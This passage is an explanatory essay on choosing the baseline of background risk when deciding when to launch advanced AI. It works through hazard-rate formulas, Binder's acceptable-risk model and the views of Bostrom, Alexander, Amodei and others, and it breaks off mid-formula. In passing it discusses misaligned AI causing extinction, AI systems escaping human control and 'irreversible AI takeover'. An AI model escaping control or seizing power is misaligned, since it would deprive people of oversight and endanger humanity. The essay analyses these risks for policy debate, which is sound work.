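# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when weighing AI risk against human misgovernance

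## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why does the timing of AI need one?

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means systems that exceed them by a wide margin. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast anyone should build such systems, and much of the disagreement is about danger. The systems might cause human extinction, but they might also help prevent wars or counter new weapons. An estimate that advanced AI carries a 10% risk of extinction therefore does not settle whether to build it. If humanity were certain to survive without AI, a 10% risk would be a strong reason not to build it. If humanity faced a 30% risk of extinction that AI would remove, building AI would improve humanity's chances of survival. Using the 10% estimate to make a choice therefore requires describing the world without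 AI and estimating its risks too.

A counterfactual baseline is the world we assume will follow without the choice under study, which here is the choice to build advanced AI now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) denies that a risk-free baseline exists. He argues that people choose between "different risky trajectories", and that the one without superintelligence includes 170,000 deaths a day and some risk of extinction, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. A baseline may also include AI that somebody else builds. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. A world without advanced AI and a world where authoritarian powers control it are different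 baselines, and we can learn little about the dangers in one from an estimate of the dangers in the other.

### What the comparison counts

AI risk is the probability that building or launching advanced AI itself causes an existential catastrophe. Background risk is the risk of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI over a stated period. A figure for background risk is meaningless without that period, and a figure for AI risk needs a launch date as well. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese points out that this figure already allows for serious efforts to make AI safe, and gives a very uncertain estimate of 50% for a superintelligence launched in 2022. Anyone weighing an immediate launch needs an estimate like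 McAleese's, for a launch on a particular date.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hilary Greaves finds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition in terms of extinction alone leaves out cases that matter to people who study these risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A collapse without recovery would cause this, and a stable world regime that blocks technical change might too. Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, describes "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and humanity may never escape it.

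Misgovernance is failure by human institutions that leads to war, lasting authoritarian rule or stagnation. It only partly overlaps with background risk. The chance of a large asteroid impact adds to background risk however well governments behave, and most wars and dictatorships, though terrible, end and leave humanity's long-run prospects open. Anyone who infers a high existential risk from the poor record of governments must also estimate the probability that some failure will be permanent.

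War complicates the baseline because it makes other dangers worse. Ord told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if great-power war could be ruled out. That total includes risk from AI, and McAleese expects war to make AI more dangerous by undermining cooperation. Adding the whole tenth to the baseline would therefore count some AI risk as a danger of the world without AI.

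Whether stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom lists the ability to create superintelligent minds among the capabilities of a mature civilization. By his definition, a ban on advanced AI that permanently kept humanity from maturity would be an existential catastrophe, even if the world were rich and peaceful. People who find that conclusion absurd need a narrower definition, which will lower their estimate of the danger of forgoing AI.

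### Turning a century's risk into a year's

Estimates of background risk usually cover a century, while decisions about AI concern years or months. The hazard rate connects them. It is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and its usual symbol is λ. If λ stays constant, the probability of surviving for t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

and the risk over those years is 1 − S(t). Engineers use the same formula for parts that fail at a constant rate, as in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. To recover the hazard rate from a risk p over T years, one turns the formula round: λ = −ln(1 − p)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm.

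A background risk of 50% per century corresponds to λ = 0.693/100, or about 0.69% a year. Dividing 50% by 100 would give 0.5% a year, which is too low. A steady 0.5% a year adds up to only 39% over the century, because each year's risk applies only to the worlds that have survived so far. For the same reason, a hazard of 1% a year for a hundred years produces a 63% risk, not 100%.

Ord's estimates imply a much lower figure. He puts total existential risk this century at one in six, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Subtracting one in ten for AI leaves one in fifteen for everything else, and −ln(14/15)/100 is about 0.07% a year. The subtraction is rough, because if AI and the other causes are independent, the remainder is 7.4% instead of 6.7%, and the hazard rate is nearer 0.08% a year. Either rate is about a tenth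 of the one implied by 50% per century.

Few people would defend a constant rate for a world that keeps inventing things. For machine parts whose failure rate changes, NIST's handbook suggests dividing time into short periods, each with its own constant rate, and the same method can be used here. An analyst who thinks engineered diseases will make the 2030s worse than the 2040s can give each decade its own λ, multiply each by ten years, and put the sum in the exponent. The analyst then has to specify when the danger comes, which a single figure for the century doesn't show.

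### The dangers of waiting and the dangers of acting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which Ord prefers to call "transition risks". A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example, since one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as launching a new technology, and does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

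Bostrom uses heart surgery, which involves both state risk and transition risk, as his model for superintelligence. A patient with advanced coronary disease faces a state risk, which is a small daily chance of a fatal attack that accumulates over time. Surgery carries a transition risk, which is a much larger one-time chance of death, but it offers many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but only if the surgeon's improving skill lowers the risk of the operation by more than the delay adds to the risk of a fatal attack.

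McAleese applied the same reasoning to AI quantitatively. Using Ord's estimates, he added up the state risks from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage and got about 0.003% a year. He then guessed that each year of AI safety research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, which would eliminate a starting risk of 50% in 50 years. On these figures, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would add in state risk. The comparison would still favour delay even if his guess were far too optimistic.

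But the background risk includes transitions too. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies at about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year. One percentage point is still twelve times as much, so McAleese's own numbers still favour some delay, but he no longer thinks it wise to wait for centuries. Spreading the risk evenly can also mislead, because a transition happens at a particular time. If a dangerous technology will come after superintelligence with or without a delay, it adds nothing to the risk of delaying. If the delay lets it arrive first, humanity must face it without superintelligent help, and its whole risk may count against the delay.

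The right hazard for the formula also depends on whose losses count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, so ordinary death is part of the danger of waiting. Bostrom assumes these people have 40 years left to live on average, which corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% a year for each person. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, so humanity's survival dominates and the formula should use the much smaller hazard of existential catastrophe. The choice of view can reverse the advice. *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's 2014 book, says that he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low relative to the transition risk of AI, which favours patience, but that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die.

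### Never, later or slower

People who argue about timing often confuse three questions: whether to launch advanced AI now or never, whether to launch it now or later, and how much to slow its development. Each question requires a different number from the baseline. The table gives these numbers for the two hazard rates above, assuming the rates stay constant.

| Question | Number needed from the baseline | At 50% per century | At one in fifteen per century |
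|---|---|---|---|
| Now or never | Total risk ever faced without advanced AI (first 1,000 years shown) | 99.9% | 50% |
| Now or later | Risk during the delay (ten years shown) | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| How much slower | Risk during one more month | 0.06% | 0.006% |

The choice between now and never depends on the hazard over the whole future, including distant centuries for which the evidence is weakest. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the total risk approaches 100% over time, and almost any AI risk looks worth taking, provided a successful launch would end the danger. But if the hazard is one in fifteen for this century and zero afterwards, the total is only 6.7%, and a 10% AI risk would exceed the danger it removed. Few people seem to want "never" in any case. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced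 AI, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.

If advanced AI will come sooner or later, the only background risk that matters in deciding whether to delay it is the risk during the delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Suppose that AI risk is 10% before such a delay, that a successful launch ends all background risk, and that the only goal is survival. Launching immediately gives a 90% chance of survival. For a ten-year delay to improve on that, AI risk would have to fall below 3.5% at the higher background hazard rate, or below 9.4% at the lower one.

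Bostrom's paper shows that these two questions can have different answers. His first model takes the person-affecting view and compares launching immediately with never launching. In that model, launching is better at any AI risk below 97%. When he adds the option of waiting while AI becomes safer, the best choice in many high-risk cases is to delay, typically for a few years. The 97% figure is therefore not a reason to launch today rather than later, because it comes from a comparison with never launching.

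The hazard during a delay may also differ from today's. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay, temporary or indefinite, in developing or launching advanced AI. Bostrom warns that enforcing one could require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarian rule, and that an economic slump could sharpen conflict. McAleese suggests that slowing other dangerous technologies along with AI could lower the hazard. An estimate of the risk during a pause therefore has to describe the paused world, including its policing and economy, rather than reuse today's risk.

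Deciding how much to slow down means comparing the background risk of one more month with the reduction in AI risk that the month would bring. This comparison makes sense only if AI risk can change, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In the same essay, he commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of models on the way to a dangerous level of capability, which would mean 84 days of waiting in total. Even if each of those days delayed superintelligence by a day, the added background risk would be about 0.16% at the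 higher hazard rate and 0.016% at the lower.

At that scale the baseline matters little, and the dispute depends mostly on safety progress, the yearly rate at which further work lowers AI risk. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Over many years the background risk becomes large enough to affect the answer. At 50% per century, that risk lowers the chance of survival by nearly seven percentage points during a ten-year slowdown, so it matters a great deal whether the true rate is closer to 50% or 5%.

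## Who argues that the world without advanced AI is dangerous?

The figure of 50% per century comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a 2023 summary of an online debate about whether to pause AI, he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years.

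He wrote that people will most likely kill themselves off with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms such as viruses. If they don't, he expected slower problems to make the world poorer and its institutions worse, including stagnation, rising totalitarianism, mob rule, falling birth rates and "dysgenics", a decline in inherited abilities such as intelligence. He did not worry much about any of this, because he thought the problems would take a few generations to become critical and new technology would change the situation first. He thought only AI and genetic enhancement of people could do that, and he considered genetic enhancement even easier to ban than AI. His pessimism about a world without AI therefore depends partly on assuming that it would also lack genetic enhancement.

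Alexander's 20% is for the destruction of the world, but his 50% covers a much broader range of bad outcomes. It includes decline toward something like Venezuela, a badly governed country that may yet recover, and he did not say how much of the 50% was death and how much was decline. If half of it were extinction and half reversible decline, the hazard rate for existential catastrophe would be 0.29% a year instead of 0.69%.

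Although Alexander put the risk from AI at 20% and the risk without it at 50%, he did not conclude that AI should go faster. He thought a short, carefully designed pause could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse. His numbers support this if we count death and decline alike as failure, spread the 50% evenly over the century, and assume that a successful launch ends the danger. A one-year pause then breaks even if it lowers AI risk from 20% to 19.4%. When Alexander adjusted a forecasting tool to restrict AI developers' computing power, the most he could delay its date for runaway AI progress was from 2040 to 2070. Those thirty extra years would add about 19% of background risk, so AI risk would have to fall from 20% to about 1.5% for the pause to break even. But the even spread understates the case for long pauses if the crisis really is a few generations away, because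 most of the danger would then come after 2070.

### The replies to Alexander

Alexander linked to six pieces of writing in support of his forecast of decline, and a commenter went through them one by one. The first was about progress slowing, not reversing. The second was about cost disease, the tendency of prices to rise in industries where productivity grows slowly, such as education. The commenter pointed out that it had accompanied 200 years of strong growth, and someone else added that growth causes it, because it appears when productivity rises faster in some industries than in others. The third, a post on the meaning of "democratic", contained no argument that totalitarianism was becoming more likely. The fourth was about intolerance of dissent among American liberals, but the Soviet Union and China had both grown under much less tolerant governments. The fifth was an abstract discussion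 of competition between governments. In the last, Alexander himself had argued that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100 and that dysgenic trends would lower average intelligence only a little.

This reply seriously weakens the forecast of decline, but it doesn't address synthetic biology, which Alexander considered the most likely disaster. If the commenter is right, either engineered disease accounts for most of the 50% or the figure is too high.

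Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, had argued that a pause probably could not become permanent without a global police state. Alexander called it silly to worry about world dictatorship here, because global treaties usually go unsigned or don't work. He added that California had more or less banned building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state. Barnett replied by email that a housing ban can have exceptions, whereas a US ban on AI is not enough if somebody can train AI in Switzerland. He also found Alexander's forecast of totalitarianism and collapsing fertility about as crazy as the idea that governments would attempt a sloppy and harmful worldwide ban on AI, so he thought it made little sense to take the first seriously and dismiss the second.

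In his answer, Alexander said he was surprised how easily governments stop things just by making them annoying to do. He reasoned that this would not hold AI back for decades, but the historical record made him say "maybe". He thought regulation might slow chips and algorithms so much that civilization loses the ability to advance before AI becomes cheap enough for anyone to build. He found that more likely than a global police state, unless AI did something like launching nuclear weapons and frightened governments into creating one. His answer partly supports Barnett, because if regulation can delay AI that long, a long pause could lead to permanent stagnation. The risk of a world without AI would then depend on how governments bring that world about.

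Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, complained that Alexander had treated AI development too much as the default. She told him that most campaigners want a long pause, during which researchers might solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If alignment turns out to be impossible, people would at least stay alive in the meantime. She wanted him to take that possibility seriously, especially since he expected civilization to decline without AI. Her point affects the comparison of 20% with 50%, which makes sense only if an AI that doesn't destroy the world will rescue it. If nobody can align advanced AI, it will not reliably remove any background risk, and a declining world without it may be the best one available.

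### Aaronson on destruction and rescue

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thought the world dangerous even without AI. He wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) while working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Even before AI, he wrote, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at "way higher than 2%", from nuclear war, runaway climate change, the collapse of ecosystems or something else. He gave about a 2% chance to the narrower possibility that the race to build generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or maybe higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with AI research, but with extreme caution.

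In an earlier post, he had said that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers had already mistaken this separate 2% figure for his estimate of AI risk, but it was closer to the level of risk he would accept.

Aaronson's estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity and the chance that it rescues humanity nearly cancel out. If both are 2%, AI doesn't change humanity's odds of survival, and the case for continuing to develop it must rest on its other benefits. If the chance of rescue is 3% instead, the odds improve by one percentage point, but AI would still do little about the dangers Aaronson saw in the world without it. Against a background risk of, say, 20%, a 3% chance of rescue would mean that AI averts fewer than one in six of the catastrophes. Alexander, by contrast, expected new technology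 to change the situation before the slower dangers he described became critical.

Aaronson also doubted that anyone could separate the causes of a catastrophe so neatly. He expected AI to be part of everything people do from this decade on, and so to have some role in whatever goes wrong. He compared this with the decline of American democracy, in which Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have played a part by helping to elect Donald Trump in 2016, though most people wouldn't call it the most important cause. He imagined that survivors of some future cataclysm will still be able to argue about how much AI had to do with it. This complicates comparisons of AI risk with background risk. If two governments trust faulty AI warnings and start a nuclear war, an analyst could count the war under either heading, but counting it under both would exaggerate the total.

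Aaronson has since become more worried about AI. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote a post of the same name. In it he called on governments to be more cautious and wished he had reached that position earlier. He was still much less confident of disaster than they were, and he gave no new probability. One reader commented that most people would prefer a quick death from AI to a slow one from the inaction or malice of other humans. Aaronson answered that demoralized people might say the same about an approaching asteroid. He wanted to work through the crises one at a time, including climate change, authoritarianism, nuclear war and uncontrolled AI. He still thought the world dangerous for other reasons, but he did not treat that as a reason to hurry AI development.

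### The alternatives that people now have in mind

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rush to superintelligence to kill everyone. In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they call nuclear war and bioterrorism "real threats" but give no probability for either. They think AI is uniquely pressing because companies are spending a significant fraction of the world's economy to make it more capable, while nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in superviruses.

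People who share their confidence hardly need an estimate of the background risk. If launching now carried a 95% risk of extinction, a steady hazard at Alexander's rate would take more than 400 years to add up to the same risk. The estimate matters much more to anyone who puts AI risk at 20%, as Alexander did, because the same hazard would reach that level in 32 years.

The world that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would still have plenty of technology. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that "now or never" is a false dichotomy. They argue that research on gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue while humanity waits, with help from narrow AI systems built for the purpose, and that people who die too early could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They think even the sick and dying have better odds this way. In *Resources for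 Chapter 13*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development for "a long period of time", but in *Can a technology really be stopped?* they say the ban needn't take away today's chatbots or self-driving cars.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It site that a monitoring regime cannot last indefinitely, so humanity will need another way out, and that smarter humans could help to solve alignment. Bostrom reports that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Alexander's forecast assumed that the world would give up genetic enhancement as well as AI, so it does not apply directly to their plan. But the plan asks governments to keep up a worldwide ban for as long as the work takes, which is a lot to ask of institutions that Alexander expected to decay. Yudkowsky and Soares do have evidence that governments can obstruct a technology, and they cite American restrictions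 on housing and nuclear power. Alexander also used the housing example, to explain how a pause might last much longer than anyone intended.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Bostrom responds that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because people would still die from age and illness. Barnett (2026) also treats these deaths as the main harm from delay in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He counts only the people alive today, partly because he expects AI systems to build a civilization of their own if they replace us.

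Barnett writes that a decade of delay would mean that nearly a billion people die whom faster medical progress might have saved. That seems too high. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, including accidents and violence. Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one. Counting lives clearly supports both choices. Ten percentage points of a population of 8 billion is 800 million people, against about 62 million deaths during a year of waiting. One percentage point is 80 million, against 620 million deaths over ten years. The break-even point is about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay, if AI would prevent all of those deaths. Barnett believes that delay would lower the risk by far less than this,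 because he considers the risk of extinction from AI very low and thinks that technologies become safer mainly because people use them and fix what goes wrong.

Charlie Guthmann, who commented on the essay, doubted that AI would save so many people so soon, since a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval. But a fixed approval time doesn't reduce the harm of delaying AI, because if AI comes a year later, the cures still come a year later. Guthmann's stronger objection is that many people die because they smoke, drink or overeat despite knowing the danger, so better medical knowledge may not save them. If AI can prevent fewer deaths, a smaller reduction in extinction risk would justify a year's delay.

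Barnett doesn't estimate the risk of war, tyranny or stagnation in a world that waits for AI, and his argument doesn't depend on one. People can want fast AI even if they don't expect civilization to collapse without it. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with the essay, guessed in the comments that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. Alexander's figure implies 6.7% over ten years, which is far higher, although it includes kinds of decline that people would survive.

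Amodei considers a different alternative, in which American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the main passage from his first essay on pacing AI. Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He infers that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The quoted passage contains no probabilities. To estimate them, an analyst would need to know how far behind the Chinese projects are, how careful they would be, and what their government would do with a lead.

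Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A better AI model isn't enough to produce drones, since a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people. He also points out that Amodei fears AI systems that escape human control, yet assumes that China's would obey the Chinese government. A large American lead might also cause a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China could move against Taiwan or attack American interests if its leaders believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. Such a war would be a result of going fast, so it would be a mistake to count it among the dangers of waiting.

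Amodei also counts ordinary illness as a harm of delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He would still accept a slowdown. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment. In his second essay, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of authoritarian AI, because China could carry on. His position depends heavily on the belief that careful developers can make the risk very small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

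Alexander now sees tyranny as a danger of building AI too fast. In 2023 he listed rising totalitarianism among the troubles of a world without AI. By 2026 he was defending Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, he gave the likely result of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction". He explains the oligarchy in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If AI systems don't take over, he expects one company to win the race and collect the income that workers now earn. The company might then merge with the most ruthless parts of its government, or either might seize control of the other. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases. He still doesn't believe restraining AI requires a dictatorship, and he compares Plan A's rules for chip factories to the existing rules for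 factories that make Xanax.

Alexander does not return in that essay to his estimate for a world without AI. He hardly expects to see such a world, since in *My AI Opinions* he gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Under Plan A, governments would let AI capabilities rise gradually and spread them among ten to fifteen companies in several countries, rather than give up AI for a century. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Stagnation would be a much smaller danger under this plan than in the world Alexander described in 2023, and most of the background risk during the ten-year delay would come from war and engineered disease.

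## How does background risk set the AI risk worth accepting?

Damon Binder's 2021 model converts a background hazard rate into an acceptable AI risk, the highest risk at which launching a superintelligent system is better than waiting. The only decision is when to launch. Binder assumes that an aligned system would end all other danger and humanity would fulfil its potential, while a misaligned one would cause human extinction. The only goal is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so benefits and suffering before the launch don't count. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds on the same condition for when delay is worthwhile, and credits it to Binder and Bostrom.

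### When waiting stops paying

As before, λ is the background hazard rate and S(t) = exp(−λt) is the chance of surviving until time t without advanced AI. Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t succeeds. Humanity reaches safety only if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds, so the overall chance is

W(t) = S(t) × p(t).

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if AI is getting safer, raises the second. Writing p′ for the yearly increase in p, the rate at which W changes is

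W′(t) = S(t) × [p′(t) − λp(t)].

This is positive as long as p′/p is greater than λ. Humanity should therefore wait while the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch exceeds the background hazard rate, and launch when the two are equal. If a launch today has an 80% chance of success and waiting another year would raise it to 81%, the proportional gain is 1.25%, so waiting is better if the background hazard is below about 1.25% a year.

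Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find that the same rule applies to timing problems such as when an animal should mature and when a worker should retire. It is best to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. For AI, the reward is a successful launch, and the discount rate is the chance of dying before it happens.

To get an acceptable AI risk from this rule, we have to specify how AI risk falls over time. Binder assumes that it falls exponentially from its starting level r₀, at a rate γ, which is the safety progress:

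r(t) = r₀ exp(−γt).

Since p = 1 − r, the yearly increase in p is γr. The condition for launching becomes γr/(1 − r) = λ, and solving it for r gives the acceptable AI risk:

r* = λ/(λ + γ).

Humanity should launch if AI risk is at or below r* and wait if it is above. The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long the wait will be but not how safe AI must become before launch.

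With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable AI risk, r*, is about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With no background hazard, r* is zero, and it is best to wait for as long as AI keeps getting safer. If AI never gets safer, r* is 100%, because waiting only adds background risk.

### One example with two baselines

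Suppose AI risk (r₀) is 20% today, as Alexander thought in 2023, and safety progress reduces it at a rate (γ) of 10% a year. With his baseline of 50% per century, counted entirely as existential catastrophe, acceptable AI risk (r*) is 6.5%. Reaching that level takes ln(r₀/r*)/γ, or about 11 years. With the baseline of one in fifteen per century that follows from Ord's estimates, acceptable AI risk is 0.7%, and reaching it takes about 34 years.

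Acceptable AI risk is almost proportional to the baseline because λ is small compared with γ, so λ/(λ + γ) is close to λ/γ. The waiting time changes only with the logarithm of the baseline. Dividing the baseline by ten therefore divides acceptable AI risk by nearly ten but adds only about 23 years to the wait. Halving the baseline adds about seven years. If two people's estimates of the danger from war and engineered disease differ tenfold, the AI risk they would accept differs almost tenfold, though in this example both would still choose not to launch AI today.

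Launching today gives an 80% chance of reaching safety. Launching on the best date gives 86.5% at the higher baseline and 97.0% at the lower one. Someone who waits 34 years because they wrongly believe in the lower baseline gets 78.6%, slightly worse than launching today. The opposite mistake, launching after 11 years when the lower baseline is correct, gives 92.8%, about four points below the best. Smaller errors lower the chance by much less. At 50% per century, any launch date between 5 and 20 years from now comes within two points of the best result.

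### What a ten-year delay has to achieve

Alexander's two figures invite a quick argument for speed: 20% is less than 50%, so AI is the smaller danger and we should build it now. But the 50% accumulates over a century, so the argument works, at best, against never launching. A delay of ten years costs 6.7% at that baseline, and it beats launching today if

exp(−10λ) × (1 − r₁₀) > 1 − r₀,

where r₁₀ is AI risk ten years from now. Starting from 20%, AI risk would have to fall below about 14.3%. At one in fifteen per century, anything below 19.4% would do. Safety progress of 3.4% a year is enough for the harder target, and 0.3% a year for the easier one. At 10% a year, AI risk would fall to 7.4% and the delay would raise the chance of reaching safety from 80% to 86%, even though the background risk for the century is more than twice the AI risk.

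The higher AI risk is today, the less a delay has to reduce it to be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, uses a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed as an example. At that level of risk, the ten-year delay that the same group recommends in its Plan A would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below 73.2%, even at Alexander's baseline. A person who puts AI risk below 6.7% cannot justify a ten-year delay at that baseline on grounds of survival, because even a perfectly safe launch afterward would not make up for the danger of waiting. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, a range that includes this limit.

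In his 2022 report, McAleese offers the rule of thumb that delaying AI will tend to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of all other existential risks, and tend to increase it if AI risk is low. This rule can be wrong about timing in both directions. McAleese puts the risk at 10% for AI and about 8% for other dangerous technologies. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year. If a year of research lowered AI risk by only 0.05 points, delay would increase total risk even though AI is the larger risk. If other risks instead came to 30%, or about 0.3 points a year, and a year of research lowered AI risk by a full point, delay would reduce total risk even though AI is the smaller risk.

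McAleese's year-by-year comparison avoids this problem. He concludes that AI development should speed up only if each year without AI adds more than about one percentage point of other risk. He starts from a 50% AI risk, so cutting that risk by one point raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. Binder's rule therefore sets a higher bar, because the background hazard would have to exceed 2% a year to cancel that gain. The thresholds differ because a background catastrophe does extra damage only if the launch would have succeeded, and in half of McAleese's cases AI would have killed humanity anyway.

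Neither calculation is well suited to a danger expected at a known time. Suppose that the whole one-in-fifteen risk comes from a single dangerous technology, which will arrive in exactly ten years, and that there is no other background risk. With AI risk at 20% and falling by 10% a year, launching just before the technology arrives gives a 92.6% chance of reaching safety. Launching just after gives 86.5%. If humanity misses the first date, it should not hurry, because the danger is over and AI is still getting safer, but the overall chance of reaching safety won't return to 92.6% until about year 33. Binder's condition compares launching now with launching a moment later, so it can fail to account for a sudden danger further in the future. McAleese considers such dangers the strongest argument for acceleration, but objects that launching early leaves less time for alignment research.

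### How quickly AI becomes safer

The 10% rate of safety progress in these examples is only an illustration, and the results are at least as sensitive to it as to the baseline. The table holds today's AI risk at 20% and shows the acceptable AI risk and the best waiting time for four rates of safety progress.

| Safety progress per year | At 50% per century | At one in fifteen per century |
|---|---|---|
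| 1% | 41%, launch now | 6.5%, wait 113 years |
| 10% | 6.5%, wait 11 years | 0.7%, wait 34 years |
| 30% | 2.3%, wait 7 years | 0.2%, wait 15 years |
| 100% | 0.7%, wait 3 years | 0.07%, wait 6 years |

The baseline matters most when safety progress is slow. At 1% a year, it determines whether to launch immediately or wait more than a century. At 100% a year, a rate that removes about 63% of the remaining risk every year, it changes the wait by little more than two years. With a background risk of 50% per century, waiting is pointless if safety progress is below 2.8% a year. Above that rate, the best wait gets longer at first, then shorter because researchers finish the work sooner.

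The best launch date also depends on how AI risk declines. If it falls in a straight line, as McAleese guesses, then at any constant background hazard below 1% a year humanity should wait the full 50 years until AI risk reaches zero. An exponential decline of 2% a year would also fit his assumptions that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by about one point in the first year. But with a background risk of 50% per century, the best plan would then be to launch after 33 years and accept an AI risk of 26%. The two kinds of decline would be almost impossible to tell apart for the first few years.

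McAleese chose the straight line because he thought two trends would offset diminishing returns: more people are joining the field, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn what kind of AI they will have to make safe. This may hold for a while, but it is hard to believe near the end. Researchers will presumably have solved the easier problems by then, yet a straight line requires them to cut the risk from 2% to 1% as quickly as they cut it from 50% to 49%. McAleese himself assumes diminishing returns when he argues against delaying AI for hundreds of years.

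Some recent estimates of safety progress are much more optimistic. The AI Futures Project supposes, again as an example, that outside assessors with the power to limit each company's risk could cut the chance of AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, or 64% over a year, which is close to the last row of the table.

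Gan also replaces Binder's single launch with an 18-month period in which AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. Danger comes both from the systems in use and from each step to a stronger one. If development afterwards resumes along the same path, the net value of one month of delay is

mA − w,

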